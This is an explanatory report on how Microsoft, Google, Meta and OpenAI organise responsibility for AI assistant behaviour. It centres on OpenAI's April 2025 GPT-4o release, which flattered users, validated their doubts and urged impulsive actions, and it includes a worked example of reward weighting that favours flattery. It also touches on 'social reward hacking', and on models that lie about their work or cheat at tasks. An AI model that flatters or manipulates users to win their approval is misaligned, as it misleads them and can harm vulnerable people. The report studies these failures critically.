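Platformer obtained a recording of the meeting at which John Montgomery, a corporate vice president of AI, explained the change. He told the team that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, were pressing very hard to get OpenAI's latest models to customers quickly. An employee asked him to reconsider, saying the company's negative effects on society had been significant. Montgomery declined because "the pressures remain the same."

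He also said that the team was "evolving" and would not disappear. More of its energy would go into the product teams, which would take over the central hub's abilities and responsibilities. The seven people who remained found they were too few to carry out their plans. On March 6, 2023, they learned on a video call that Microsoft was eliminating the team as part of 10,000 job cuts across the company.

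Most of Platformer's other evidence comes from unnamed employees, who had reason to be upset. The recording is stronger evidence because in it a manager gives the reasons to his own staff, months before the company had to defend them in public. The commercial pressure was real, since Microsoft had told investors that each percentage point of the search market it took from Google would bring in $2 billion a year.

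Microsoft closed the group that had helped designers use its responsible-AI rules but kept the Office of Responsible AI, which wrote them. Platformer counted three groups at Microsoft still working on AI's risks. Microsoft said that over six years it had increased the number of people accountable for its principles, both in the Office of Responsible AI and in product teams.

### The Bing Image Creator memo

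A 2022 memo best shows what the team could and couldn't do. Microsoft was preparing Bing Image Creator, which uses OpenAI's DALL-E system to make pictures from written descriptions. In tests, prompts with just an artist's name and a medium, such as painting or photography, produced images almost impossible to tell from the artist's own work. The team thought few artists had probably agreed to have models trained on their work. It also objected to OpenAI's new terms, which gave users full ownership of the images they created.

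The team proposed several remedies, including blocking users from entering the names of living artists and creating a marketplace that would offer an artist's real work to anyone who searched for that name. Employees told Platformer that Microsoft adopted neither idea and launched the tool in a few test countries anyway. Microsoft replied that it had changed the tool before launch to address concerns in the memo, and that the memo had led to more work by its responsible-AI staff.

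These accounts are compatible. The memo listed several strategies, and Microsoft may have adopted milder ones than the two that staff remembered. But Microsoft did not identify the modifications in its reply, as Platformer reported it, so an outsider can't judge whether they dealt with the main problem.

In the memo, the team presented much of its case as a matter of brand risk, warning that complaints from artists could damage Microsoft's reputation and that this was reason enough to act. A team with no power to block a product has to talk this way to the people who can change it, even though people who worry about artists' livelihoods don't naturally do so.

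Nothing in Platformer's reporting suggests that Microsoft's ethics and society team could stop a launch. The team could find a failure and suggest a fix, but others decided whether to act, so it was never an owner in the sense used here. By cutting the team, Microsoft lost a group outside the product teams with the time and skill to look for harms that no rule yet covered. That loss is serious for assistants, because new kinds of misbehavior tend to appear before anyone has written a rule against them.

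The effects of the cuts are harder to determine. Microsoft's new Bing chatbot was behaving badly in public by early 2023, and Meyer (2023) called its safeguards insufficient in *Microsoft's A.I. ethics layoffs send a worrying signal*. The smaller team still existed when the chatbot launched, and nobody has shown that a team of 30 would have caught the problems that the team of seven missed.

### The case for moving the work into product teams

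There was a serious argument for Montgomery's plan, even if speed was the immediate reason. An ethicist who works beside the engineers hears about a design early, while a central reviewer may not see it until a week before launch. A Microsoft spokesperson told Meyer that the company had increased the number of people in product teams dedicated to its AI principles, and that it sometimes had to adjust team structures to be more effective.

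Interviews by Ali and colleagues support this point. Ethics staff said their advice worked best when a product was still an idea. But teams often came to them after training a model, when any serious objection left the team rushing to respond. One interviewee thought involving ethics staff early would remove most of the product teams' anger at ethics review.

A small central team also can't review everything. At the rate Microsoft reported for 2025–26, each of 30 reviewers would have had to finish a generative AI review every three working days, and each of seven would have had to finish more than one a day. A director at a large technology company told Ali and colleagues that small teams could not keep auditing all of its products. He said he had never needed to consult the fairness team and that ethical problems rarely surfaced, although academics had repeatedly criticized his part of the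 company for racial bias in its algorithms. He was right about the workload, but his confidence shows why a company might want someone from outside the product team to review its work.

Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology at the Hertie School in Berlin, told Meyer that when she visited Microsoft several years earlier, it had embedded ethical principles across the organization. But she thought the arrangement was "probably not long-term stable" without the extra team at the center. An embedded ethicist reports to someone who wants the product to ship. Few colleagues nearby do the same job, so if the ethicist leaves or gives in, there may be nobody left to notice.

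### What interviews with ethics staff show

Three interview studies help explain how an ethics team's good intentions can fail to shape a product. For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people from 19 organizations, mostly in the United States and mostly in late 2019. Fourteen of them did their responsible-AI work alone, and 11 did it as volunteers outside their official jobs. One recalled that people tended to respond to a new concern by asking, "Whose job is this?" Work often went undone because people were unsure of their roles, and whether a concern got a hearing depended partly on the seniority of the person who raised it.

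Rakova and colleagues saw promise in specialists who work across or inside product groups. But they found that embedded staff often had to express their results in the product team's terms, such as clicks, new users or the rate at which customers leave. This would be a particular problem with sycophancy, because users tend to like an assistant that flatters them. An ethicist who wants less flattery may have to argue against the figures that make the team look successful.

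Ali and colleagues conducted 25 interviews, 21 with people who worked on or studied responsible AI. They found that launches generally took priority. A former engineer and ethics worker said that sometimes no vice president would back the team if it got in the way of a launch. Success also depended on numbers. Engineers who received a fairness tool would ask what score they had to reach, a question that often had no good answer. An intern had to look for proof that slowing down a feature would save the company more money than it cost, but never saw any that strong.

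Frequent reorganizations made matters worse. The same intern had three bosses in three months. Ethics staff without formal authority depend on knowing which engineers will listen, and each reorganization can make some of that knowledge obsolete. Microsoft's product teams may have gained capable people in October 2022, but those people probably lost contacts that had made them effective.

With so little formal support, individuals took on the risk themselves. One interviewee, Dave (a pseudonym), had started the AI ethics work at his company. He left because he expected to be the one who would have to expose a problem near or after a launch, with no protection. Others learned to avoid words like "fairness" and to offer help making a better product. The discussion of brand damage in the Bing memo was a similar tactic.

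Widder and Nafus (2023), in *Dislocated accountabilities in the "AI supply chain"*, interviewed 27 AI engineers in industry, open source and academia, and found that they often did not regard the questions in responsible-AI guidelines as theirs to answer. Modern AI systems combine many ready-made components handled by many different people. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) summarizes this research as showing that people take responsibility only for the components they directly control and may ignore harm elsewhere. A product team that builds on someone else's model can easily treat flattery as the model maker's problem, while the model maker blames how the product uses the model.

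The interviews cover only people who agreed to talk. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 professionals, many of whom declined because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice, and Rakova and colleagues found participants through referrals. Unhappy staff may be overrepresented, or the unhappiest may have been too afraid to take part. The interviews are good evidence of how ethics work stalls inside companies, but they can't show whether central or embedded teams produce better-behaved assistants, because none of the studies compared the products.

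### Google's and Meta's reorganizations

Google also broke up a central review team, but most of its staff moved to trust and safety. The Responsible Innovation team, known as RESIN, checked internal projects against Google's AI principles and had carried out more than 500 reviews. In January 2024, WIRED (excerpted by OODA Loop) cited four people familiar with the changes in reporting that the team had lost its leader and was being restructured.

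According to Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team*, Jen Gennai, the team's founder and leader, left, and 90% of the staff moved to trust and safety. The other 10% stayed in the compliance unit, according to HyScaler's *Discover Google AI Ethics Team Crumbles As Leader Departs And Faces Restructuring*. WIRED's sources said that nobody lost a job, but that nobody had told them how the reviews would work in future. A Google spokesperson defended the move by saying that trust-and-safety work was already "baked into our product reviews and plans."

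That argument is reasonable if the reviewers had been too far from products to influence them. The danger is that they might have spent more and more of their time on scammers, because trust and safety at Google deals with abuse of its services. Or they might have taught their new colleagues to look for faults in the product too. OpenAI instead merged safety with research in 2026.

Meta's change was closest to what Montgomery had described. In November 2023, after a report in The Information, Meta confirmed that it had broken up its Responsible AI team. Most of the staff moved to the group that built its generative AI products, and others went to AI infrastructure. Meta said they would continue to work on preventing harm from AI. The team may not have had much power before the breakup. Business Insider had reported earlier that year that the team had little autonomy and had to negotiate at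 length with other groups before it could carry out its ideas.

### Meta's chatbot standards

In August 2025, Jeff Horwitz of Reuters reported on a Meta document of more than 200 pages called *GenAI: Content Risk Standards*. It defined which chatbot replies staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training Meta's AI products. It was therefore a behavior specification, though it focused on the limits of acceptable conduct.

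The document permitted chatbots to hold romantic conversations with children, within limits. It also let them help users argue that one race is less intelligent than another, and produce false information about people as long as the chatbots said it was untrue. According to the document, Meta's chief ethicist and its legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the standards.

Meta confirmed the document was genuine. It said the examples involving children were wrong and inconsistent with its policies, and that it had removed them after Reuters asked. A spokesperson admitted that enforcement had been inconsistent. Meta had not revised other passages Reuters raised, and it declined to share the new version. Later that month, it told TechCrunch that it would train its chatbots not to discuss self-harm, suicide or eating disorders with teenagers, and to avoid potentially inappropriate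 romantic conversations with them.

There is no public evidence that the Responsible AI team, had it not been broken up, would have reviewed the document or prevailed if it had objected. The list of approvals suggests that the failure came from dividing the review among several groups. Lawyers could check for legal risk, policy staff for public controversy, and engineers for whether contractors could apply the rules consistently. Each group might do its own part well and assume that another had asked whether a chatbot should flirt with a child at all. This is the problem of many hands again, and *No One to Blame* (2026) includes it in a framework of conditions that prevent accountability for AI.

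According to the standards, the permitted replies also weren't necessarily ideal or even preferable. That may have made the reviewers less careful, since a line between acceptable and unacceptable replies can look like a technical matter. But in training, a model can learn what to do from an example marked acceptable. Meta had the departmental sign-offs and still changed its rules about children only after a reporter called, which suggests that adding more sign-offs isn't enough to fix assistant misbehavior.

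### Microsoft's arrangements in 2026

Microsoft now combines a central office with staff in product teams. Natasha Crampton is its Chief Responsible AI Officer. Corporate vice presidents from every part of the business sit on a Responsible AI Council, which holds quarterly oversight meetings. Below them, division leaders put policy into practice with the help of "responsible AI champions" in the product groups. The program's leaders also regularly brief a committee of the company's board.

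Brad Smith, the company's president, leads the council with Kevin Scott, one of the two executives Montgomery named in 2022 as the source of the pressure to ship. Scott surely has the authority to delay a product, an authority the ethics and society team never had. It is unclear from the council's structure whether he would use it to delay a launch he wants himself.

Some of the closed team's work has resumed under other names. In 2025, the Office of Responsible AI started an Emerging Technologies program to advise teams on capabilities that formal policy may not yet cover, such as an assistant's memory of past conversations. This resembles that team's job of creating rules where there were none. Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026) also describes a rebuilt Standard, with core requirements that always apply and others for particular situations.

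One of the new sets of requirements, the Sensitive Interactions Policy, comes close to addressing the sister's complaint. It covers assistants that hold open-ended conversations, remember their users and adapt to them. Teams must use techniques to prevent the assistant from acting like a person, set boundaries that help users avoid emotional entanglement, and add protections for young people. A reviewer could now cite this policy to object to an assistant that tells a sleepless man how clearly he sees his life, whereas in 2022 the reviewer might have had to argue from a general principle.

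Bing Image Creator now offers Microsoft's own image model, MAI-Image-2. Microsoft's safety case study of the model lists explicit violence, nudity and child safety as the key risks its developers identified. The list does not include imitating living artists, which the ethics and society team had worried about most. Microsoft may deal with that elsewhere, perhaps as a copyright issue. Still, reviewers tend to find the risks they are told to look for, and the team Microsoft closed had specialized in adding risks to the list.

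Complaints after release go through a process that began in computer security. The Microsoft Security Response Center received more than 11,000 submissions in 2025, and over 600 became full AI safety or security cases. Microsoft classed 28% of reported cases as "not a vulnerability" and 13% as harm derived from AI. The center has clear procedures and, unlike a support desk, people who can investigate. But most of its reports come from researchers who know how to report a flaw. A letter about a brother who has stopped seeing his doctor doesn't look like a security report, so someone would have to recognize it as evidence about the model.

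Microsoft has also started to write down how its models should behave. Microsoft AI, the part of the company that builds its MAI models, has drafted a *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*. The September 2026 draft runs to 37 pages and should guide model development from 2027, according to Revell (2026) in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*. Woollacott (2026) reported in *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* that the company is asking the public for comments.

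The draft puts human control ahead of capability and of finishing a task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). A model must accept being shut down, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules to complete it. Microsoft was not yet using the draft in training when the draft was published, so there are no results to judge.

The code comes from the unit that trains the models, which is much closer to the training rewards than the ethics and society team ever was. But the code covers only Microsoft's own models, and its Copilot products can also run on other developers' models. If one of those models flatters a user, Microsoft can rewrite the system prompt, add a filter or switch models, but it may have to ask the supplier to change the training that produced the flattery.

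## How model-behavior teams shape an assistant, and what joining post-training changes

When a supplier retrains a model to flatter people less, the job falls to the people who decide how the model should speak and act. At OpenAI, this was a team called Model Behavior until late summer 2025. An OpenAI job advertisement described it as a small group of tastemakers, designers, product managers and researchers, "responsible for how OpenAI's models behave". In April 2025 the team noticed that a new version of ChatGPT was too eager to please, but OpenAI released it.

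### From a sentence to a habit

A company that doesn't want its assistant to flatter people can start by writing that down, as OpenAI had done before the April release. Fortune quoted a line from the Model Spec, the company's behavior specification, saying that the assistant "exists to help the user, not flatter them".

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains the rank of each rule in the Spec. Users and developers cannot override a few hard rules, such as the one against helping to make a bomb. Most of the others, including the rule against sycophancy, are defaults that apply until someone asks for something else. A user's writing style can shift the assistant's tone, but only an explicit instruction can override the default of truthfulness. The man who had not slept for a week might therefore get a warmer tone without asking for one, but the assistant could not mislead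 him just because he evidently enjoyed being praised.

People can agree on a rule like this and still disagree about particular replies, so the Spec's writers add short examples, most of which pair a good reply with a bad one. In one, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. The good reply provides it, while the bad one starts by raising ethical objections. For the sleepless man, the writers might contrast a reply that praises his courage with one that asks what his doctor thinks.

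OpenAI writes the Spec mainly for people, and it doesn't change the model until somebody turns it into training. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI's post-mortem on its April release, describes that process. The reward for each answer combines several signals, including whether the answer is correct, helpful, safe, in line with the Spec and popular with users. Someone also has to decide how much each signal counts, and so has to weigh the sentence about flattery against everything else the company wants from the model.

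Much of a model-behavior specialist's skill is turning taste into something usable in training. For its current personality role on agents, OpenAI wants people who can explain why one reply feels thoughtful and another does not, and turn such judgments into tests, automatic graders and rewards.

A finished candidate then goes through checks before release. In its post-mortem OpenAI described how these stood in the spring of 2025:

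| Check | What OpenAI looked for | Weight in the release decision |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Math, coding, chat performance, personality, general usefulness | Informed it |
| Hands-on testing by model designers ("vibe checks") | Whether the model feels helpful, respectful and true to the Spec | Informed it |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly direct harm by malicious users; also answers on subjects like suicide and health | Could block a launch |
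| Tests for hallucination (made-up facts) and deception | False or dishonest answers | Mostly tracked progress |
| A/B tests, in which a small share of users try the new model | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, side-by-side preferences, usage | Informed it |

The tests that could stop a release therefore checked mainly for misuse by users with bad intentions, the same people the enforcement teams were looking for. A model that flattered well-meaning people could pass these tests.

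Even with a careful process, a model's behavior doesn't fully match the Spec. OpenAI usually writes the Spec to describe behavior up to three months ahead of what its models do, and no training run can cover every situation. Training can also produce the opposite of the behavior the Spec describes. OpenAI treats that as a serious bug and fixes it by changing either the model's behavior or the Spec.

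### How a thumbs-up can change the winner

The scores in this example are invented. Suppose the sleepless man's message comes up in training and the model writes two replies. One flatters him by saying that few people see their own lives so clearly. The other says candidly that a week without sleep is a bad time to quit a job, and suggests calling his doctor. The main reward signal, which covers accuracy and the Spec, gives the flattering reply 0.45 and the candid one 0.75. A second signal, which estimates how likely a user is to click thumbs-up, gives them 0.90 and 0.40.

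The total reward is a weighted sum, in which *w* is the weight on the thumbs-up signal:

total = (1 − *w*) × main score + *w* × thumbs-up score

| Weight on thumbs-up (*w*) | Flattering reply | Candid reply | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.450 | 0.750 | Candid |
| 0.3 | 0.585 | 0.645 | Candid |
| 0.4 | 0.630 | 0.610 | Flattering |

The order reverses once *w* passes 0.375. The rule against flattery is still in place, and the main signal favors the candid reply as strongly as before, but that signal now has less weight. Even a lead of 0.02 affects the model, because training repeats such comparisons over many prompts and the model learns whatever the winning replies have in common.

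Two changes that are harmless alone can also do damage together. If *w* stays at 0.3 and another adjustment makes the main signal reward flattery slightly more, so that the flattering reply scores 0.55 on it instead of 0.45, the flattering reply wins by 0.655 to 0.645. An engineer who tested either change alone would have seen the candid reply win and had no reason to object.

### The release of April 2025

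Something like this seems to have happened to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It believed the votes had probably amplified the shift, because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

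Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that engineers made many versions of the update and narrowed them to a handful that did best on tests of intelligence and safety. OpenAI tried these on some of its users, and a version that staff called HH stood out. Users preferred its answers and, according to four employees, were more likely to come back to it daily. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, was overseeing the update, and the rate at which people returned had become an important measure of success. When his team began tracking usage in early 2023, some colleagues had asked why it mattered whether people used ChatGPT.

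HH then went to Model Behavior for its vibe check. A member of the team told the reporters that the team thought HH felt off. It pushed too hard to keep the conversation going, and it validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem. OpenAI gave the metrics more weight and finished releasing HH on Friday, April 25. Altman announced that the update had improved intelligence and personality.

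Users noticed the flattery at once. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. OpenAI later acknowledged that the model had also validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

Late on Sunday night, OpenAI staff changed the system prompt, the quickest fix available. On Monday they began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours. Teams met in San Francisco that day to find the cause, and concluded that training had put too much weight on exchanges that users liked. In its first public statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company similarly blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

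The version OpenAI restored, known as GG, dated from late March. OpenAI described it as more balanced, and it surely was more balanced than HH. But Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that GG was one of them. OpenAI kept it because going back further would have lost gains in math, science and coding. Hundreds of millions of people were therefore left using a model with a milder form of the same fault. A release test for sycophancy might have shown how much milder, but OpenAI had not finished building one.

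### Why the warning lost

The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. In its post-mortem, OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, that some were more worried about a change in tone and style, and that some felt the model was slightly off. Employees who spoke to the reporters remembered a more definite complaint and a channel devoted to it. OpenAI had an interest in making the warning look vague, and staff who turned out to be right may remember being clearer than they were. They agree on the important facts, though. Experienced testers were uneasy, OpenAI had no specific release test for sycophancy, and managers knew about the unease when they chose to go ahead. The company later described that decision as the wrong call.

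A researcher had already identified the risk of "sycophant models" in 2021, and Anthropic developed an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022. A simple test is to ask a model the same factual question twice, claiming opposite opinions, and see whether the answer changes. OpenAI was researching emotional reliance but had not incorporated that research into its release process.

The A/B test was also weaker evidence than it looked. OpenAI had trained the update partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, then judged it partly on the same kind of vote, so a model that had learned to please people was likely to do well. The test's usage figures had a similar flaw, since they improve when a lonely person comes back every night because the assistant calls him brilliant.

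The managers had some reason to overrule Model Behavior, whose objection rested on taste, because the candidate had done well on the formal tests. Testers sometimes dislike a change because it is unfamiliar, and a company that let any uneasy tester stop a launch would release very little. But OpenAI could have kept HH in limited testing for another week or two while someone worked out what was bothering the testers. The delay would have been a small setback compared with the risk of releasing the model to a service that 500 million people used each week.

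The Model Behavior team saw the failure, and OpenAI had publicly made the team responsible for how the models behaved, but it lacked the authority to hold the release. Neither the post-mortem nor the newspaper investigation names the person who made the final decision. OpenAI wrote only that "we" made it, which doesn't show who must decide differently next time.

### The promise to block a launch

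OpenAI promised in the post-mortem to explicitly approve a model's behavior before each launch, and to treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality as possible reasons to stop a launch. It committed to blocking releases based on "proxy measurements or qualitative signals", even when the A/B tests looked good. Under that policy, Model Behavior's objection could have blocked the April release. OpenAI did not specify who would approve or reject a model's behavior. It also planned to let some volunteers try new models early, and to announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

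In the spring of 2025, most of the OpenAI tests that could block a launch concerned misuse. The company has since built more tests. By March 2026 it had separate assessments for sycophancy and personality, and it had published Model Spec Evals, a set of scenarios meant to cover as many of the Spec's statements as possible. OpenAI reported that its models' compliance had improved over time, though it noted that judging older models against newer rules put them at a small disadvantage. Its November 2026 post *Managing frontier AI risk* describes alignment testing when staff begin using a model internally, and covers both misalignment and misuse after release.

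It is harder to tell whether a tester's objection can now outweigh good metrics. Commercial pressure to please users continued. GPT-5, released in August 2025, flattered people less, and many of them found it cold. OpenAI restored access to GPT-4o and made GPT-5 "warmer and friendlier", a change it said did not make the model more sycophantic. In October, Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the new, safer model wasn't connecting with users, according to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. A linked memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

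The next month, OpenAI presented its most-used model as "now warmer" in *GPT‑5.1* (2025). Zvi Mowshowitz, a critic who follows the company closely, titled his response *GPT 5.1 Follows Custom Instructions and Glazes*, using a slang word for lavish flattery. One critic's opinion doesn't settle whether the model flatters users, and warmth isn't the same as flattery. A good doctor can be kind to the sleepless man and still tell him to go to bed. But the two are close enough that a team told to win users back will be tempted to accept some flattery along with the warmth.

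A convincing test of the promise would be a high-scoring model that users loved but OpenAI held back because its testers were uneasy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe no such case between April and November 2025. That is weak evidence against the company, because they were not investigating every launch and outsiders usually see only released models.

A harmless failure suggests that the new tests still have gaps. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* recounts how the company's models, starting with GPT-5.1, began to mention goblins and gremlins more and more often in their metaphors. OpenAI traced the habit partly to training for "Nerdy", one of the personalities that users can choose for ChatGPT, in which staff had unknowingly rewarded such language. No test score collapsed, and the mentions increased from one model to the next until they were hard to miss. A reward intended for one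 optional personality had affected the models more widely, and a reward that happened to favor flattery could do the same.

Optional personalities make it harder to say who is responsible for an assistant's behavior. OpenAI now lets users choose among styles such as "candid", "quirky" and "friendly", which is a reasonable way to serve hundreds of millions of people with different tastes. It also lets the company treat an agreeable assistant as something the user asked for. Under the Spec, users who choose a friendly tone should still get truthful answers, but somebody has to test each style to make sure they do.

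### Fourteen researchers change departments

In August 2025, four months after the HH release, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff in a memo that the Model Behavior team would join the larger Post Training group. TechCrunch saw the memo, and TechBriefly's *OpenAI merges Model Behavior team into Post Training* (2025) summarizes TechCrunch's report. About 14 researchers moved and began reporting to Max Schwarzer, who led Post Training. An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed the changes.

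The team had worked on every OpenAI model since GPT-4. Besides sycophancy, it had dealt with political bias and how the models should discuss AI consciousness. Its founding leader, Joanne Jang, left the team to start OAI Labs, an OpenAI research group that would invent ways for people to work with AI beyond chat. She reported to Chen in that role.

Chen's stated reason was that personality had become critical to how OpenAI develops its models, so the people who shape it should work closer to the core of that development. The April release supports this argument. Model Behavior first saw HH near the end of the process, when objecting meant delaying a finished product that users liked. If its members had been involved when engineers decided how much weight to give users' votes, they might have corrected the mistake before HH existed. Ethics staff at other companies had described the same problem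 of being brought in too late.

The current personality listing describes the work inside post-training. OpenAI expects staff to improve reward models, work with the teams that handle a model's earlier training, and follow a problem from "observing a subtle behavioral failure" to the launch of a fix. A person in that job could read the sister's letter and work on the next model's replies, which nobody on a policy-enforcement team could do alone.

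The case against the merger is that the team now reports to the head of the department whose work it checks. Post Training has to deliver better models on a schedule. A tester who thinks the newest model is too flattering must now persuade a manager whose own group built it and whose success depends partly on releasing it. The tester can lose that argument without anyone outside the department knowing about it. The job described in the same listing also includes studying which behaviors create trust, satisfaction and "continued use". Those are sensible things for a company to know, but measures of approval and return visits misled OpenAI in April.

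OpenAI made a similar change on a larger scale in July 2026, when it moved its safety team into research. According to The Next Web, Chen reasoned that safety staff would take part in decisions about a model from the start instead of checking it at the end. Critics replied that a safety team inside research is less independent than one that reports separately, and has less leverage to delay a product.

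Model Behavior had little of that leverage to lose by joining Post Training. The teams were still separate in April 2025, when Model Behavior objected to HH and OpenAI released it anyway. A separate team without a veto can make a disagreement visible to senior managers, which is useful but didn't protect anyone that weekend. The merger probably makes it easier to fix faults that nobody gains from keeping, such as apologizing too much or agreeing with bad arithmetic. It is more dangerous when a fault makes the product popular, because the people who find the fault then need someone outside their department who can stop the release and has no incentive to ship it on schedule.

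Some of that outside scrutiny could come from OpenAI's Model Policy team, which defines criteria for evaluating how well models reason about safety. But the team covers recognizably dangerous subjects, such as mental health and teen safety, and an assistant's praise for a business plan or a decision to leave a job could easily fall outside them. Its scrutiny may also be less independent because safety and post-training have both been part of the research organization since July 2026.

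### Who does the work now

It is not publicly clear who leads the team. Schwarzer, by then a vice president of research, announced in March 2026 that he was leaving for Anthropic, according to exchange4media's *OpenAI’s VP of Research Max Schwarzer joins Anthropic* (2026). Within about seven months of the memo, the team had lost both its founder and the manager who had taken it over.

Christina Kim, a research lead in post-training, and a product manager who specialized in model behavior discussed GPT-5.1's personality on OpenAI's podcast. OpenAI's job listing for the agent personality role doesn't name a lead. That role and the one on the Personality & Model Behavior team may belong to one coherent program. Alternatively, they might produce a chat assistant that has learned not to flatter users and an agent that still flatters them, especially if each team has its own rewards and tests.

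The Model Spec has no single named owner either. Anyone at OpenAI can comment on it or propose a change, dozens of people have contributed text, and a "broad set of cross-functional stakeholders" approves the final version. OpenAI argues, reasonably, that nobody can keep all of a model's behavior, its training and the consequences in their head, so reviewers from research, product, policy and law catch different mistakes. It also reports that people reach real agreement surprisingly often once they have to write the tradeoffs down precisely.

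OpenAI's arrangement resembles Meta's, where several departments approved chatbot standards that none of them should have accepted. Unlike Meta, OpenAI publishes its rules, so outsiders can object without waiting for a reporter to obtain them. But approval by many departments doesn't settle who must act when the rules are sound and the model doesn't follow them, as happened with HH.

Jason Wolfe, a researcher on the Alignment team, is the closest thing the document has to a public face, and he explained it on another episode of OpenAI's podcast. If his team does most of the drafting, the people who write the sentence about flattery work in a different group from the people who set the rewards. But presenting the document doesn't necessarily mean he owns it, and OpenAI has not described him as its owner.

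OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes the revision of October 29, 2026, which rebuilt the Spec on five values for its models: being faithful to what people intend, minimizing harm, being honest and open, helping people decide for themselves, and acting with care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the Spec and trains models to respect its boundaries, developers direct the model within those boundaries, and users direct its work subject to both. This describes who can instruct the model, but it assigns the text to the company as a whole, so the revision didn't settle which team is responsible for it.

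The new version gives more useful guidance for the case of the sleepless man. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes passages in which OpenAI warns against a model that "optimizes for immediate approval". According to these passages, the model should consider how a user might respond to overlooked consequences or a chance to think more carefully, raise such points where appropriate, and then leave the decision to the user. A model following this guidance would ask the man whether he would still want to quit his job after a few nights' sleep. It is less clear whether that is enough for someone who may be too ill to judge, and a preference for respecting people's choices could lead a model to give way too soon.

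The revision also removed most of the detailed guidance on style. The February 2025 version, which OpenAI introduced in *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, had whole sections on being approachable and using an appropriate style. OpenAI has argued that capable models no longer need some of the older instructions because they learn the behavior in training. Mowshowitz thought most of the edits were improvements, but he regretted the loss of lines about loving humanity and being curious, which he did not consider matters of style. He also saw a wider contrast between OpenAI's document, which relies on rules for how to act, and Claude's constitution, which puts more emphasis on character.

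The cuts to written guidance on tone probably give the people in post-training more discretion, because the model's manner depends more on their graders, examples and taste. That may produce better conversation than a long list of instructions would. It also makes some failures harder for outsiders to challenge, because a user who dislikes the assistant's manner has less written guidance to cite.

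One smaller edit affects agents that go beyond their instructions. Users could not previously override the principle that a model should control and communicate the side effects of its actions. It is now a user-level principle, so a user can explicitly set it aside. Mowshowitz noted that this may change little in practice, given what users could already permit. The change appears in the Spec's public changelog, but the entry he quotes doesn't identify who asked for it or who would have to reconsider it if an agent deleted the wrong files.

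## What alignment research groups do, and what happened when they were dissolved

Alignment researchers also study failures such as an agent deleting the wrong files, and they probably understand better than anyone else in the company how training produces bad conduct. But discovering a fault doesn't change the assistant, so someone still has to test for that fault before each release, and someone has to be willing to hold a model back because of it.

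### How a finding becomes a release test

Alignment groups develop training methods, such as learning from people's choices between two replies. They also build tests, such as ones that check whether a model lies about its work or cheats at a task it can't finish. Other findings concern how models may behave once they are more capable, and may have no use in a product for years.

A finding about a fault such as sycophancy has to go through four steps before it can protect anyone:

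1. **Result.** A researcher shows that models tend to abandon a correct answer when the user disagrees.
2. **Repeatable evaluation.** The researcher turns this into a fixed set of conversations and a rule for grading the replies, so that staff can compare this month's model with last month's.
3. **Place in the release process.** Somebody runs the evaluation on every candidate and gives the score to the people who decide on the launch.
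4. **Threshold.** The company settles on a score below which it will fix the model or keep it back.

Researchers can do the first step and most of the second alone. The third needs the cooperation of whoever runs releases, and the fourth needs a manager senior enough to accept a delay. A finding can easily stall partway even when everyone agrees it is important.

Anthropic was already testing Claude for sycophancy in 2022, before releasing it to the public, so OpenAI did not lack scientific knowledge of the problem when it released the flattering version of GPT-4o in April 2025.

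### The study of emotional use

OpenAI had also been working on a closely related problem. In late 2024, its researchers and the MIT Media Lab studied how turning to ChatGPT for company or comfort affects people. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) treat this as an alignment question. They warn of "social reward hacking", in which a model wins a user's approval by flattering them or mirroring their feelings, but harms their well-being later.

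In the first half of the work, OpenAI studied real use, mainly of Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk with ChatGPT aloud. It compared a random sample of voice users with "power users", who had been among the top 1,000 senders of voice messages on at least one day. OpenAI used classifiers to check more than 3 million conversations for signs such as loneliness in the user or pet names used by the assistant, without employees having to read them. It also collected 4,076 responses to a short survey, 1,743 of them from power users.

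Most people rarely showed the emotional signs, even among roughly 6,000 power users who spoke mainly English. The signs were concentrated in about a tenth of that group, and a few people showed them in more than half of their conversations. Only a minority in either group considered ChatGPT a friend. The survey relied on volunteers, but those who called ChatGPT a friend also showed more of the signs in their conversations, which is some reason to trust both measures.

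OpenAI's A/B tests averaged results over all users, which would hide these people almost completely. A new model could seriously harm one user in a thousand and still look like an improvement.

The second half was a randomized trial, which Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe in full in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. They recruited 2,539 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and 981 finished. They randomly assigned people to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice, and also to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic, which made nine groups of about 109. Questionnaires measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use.

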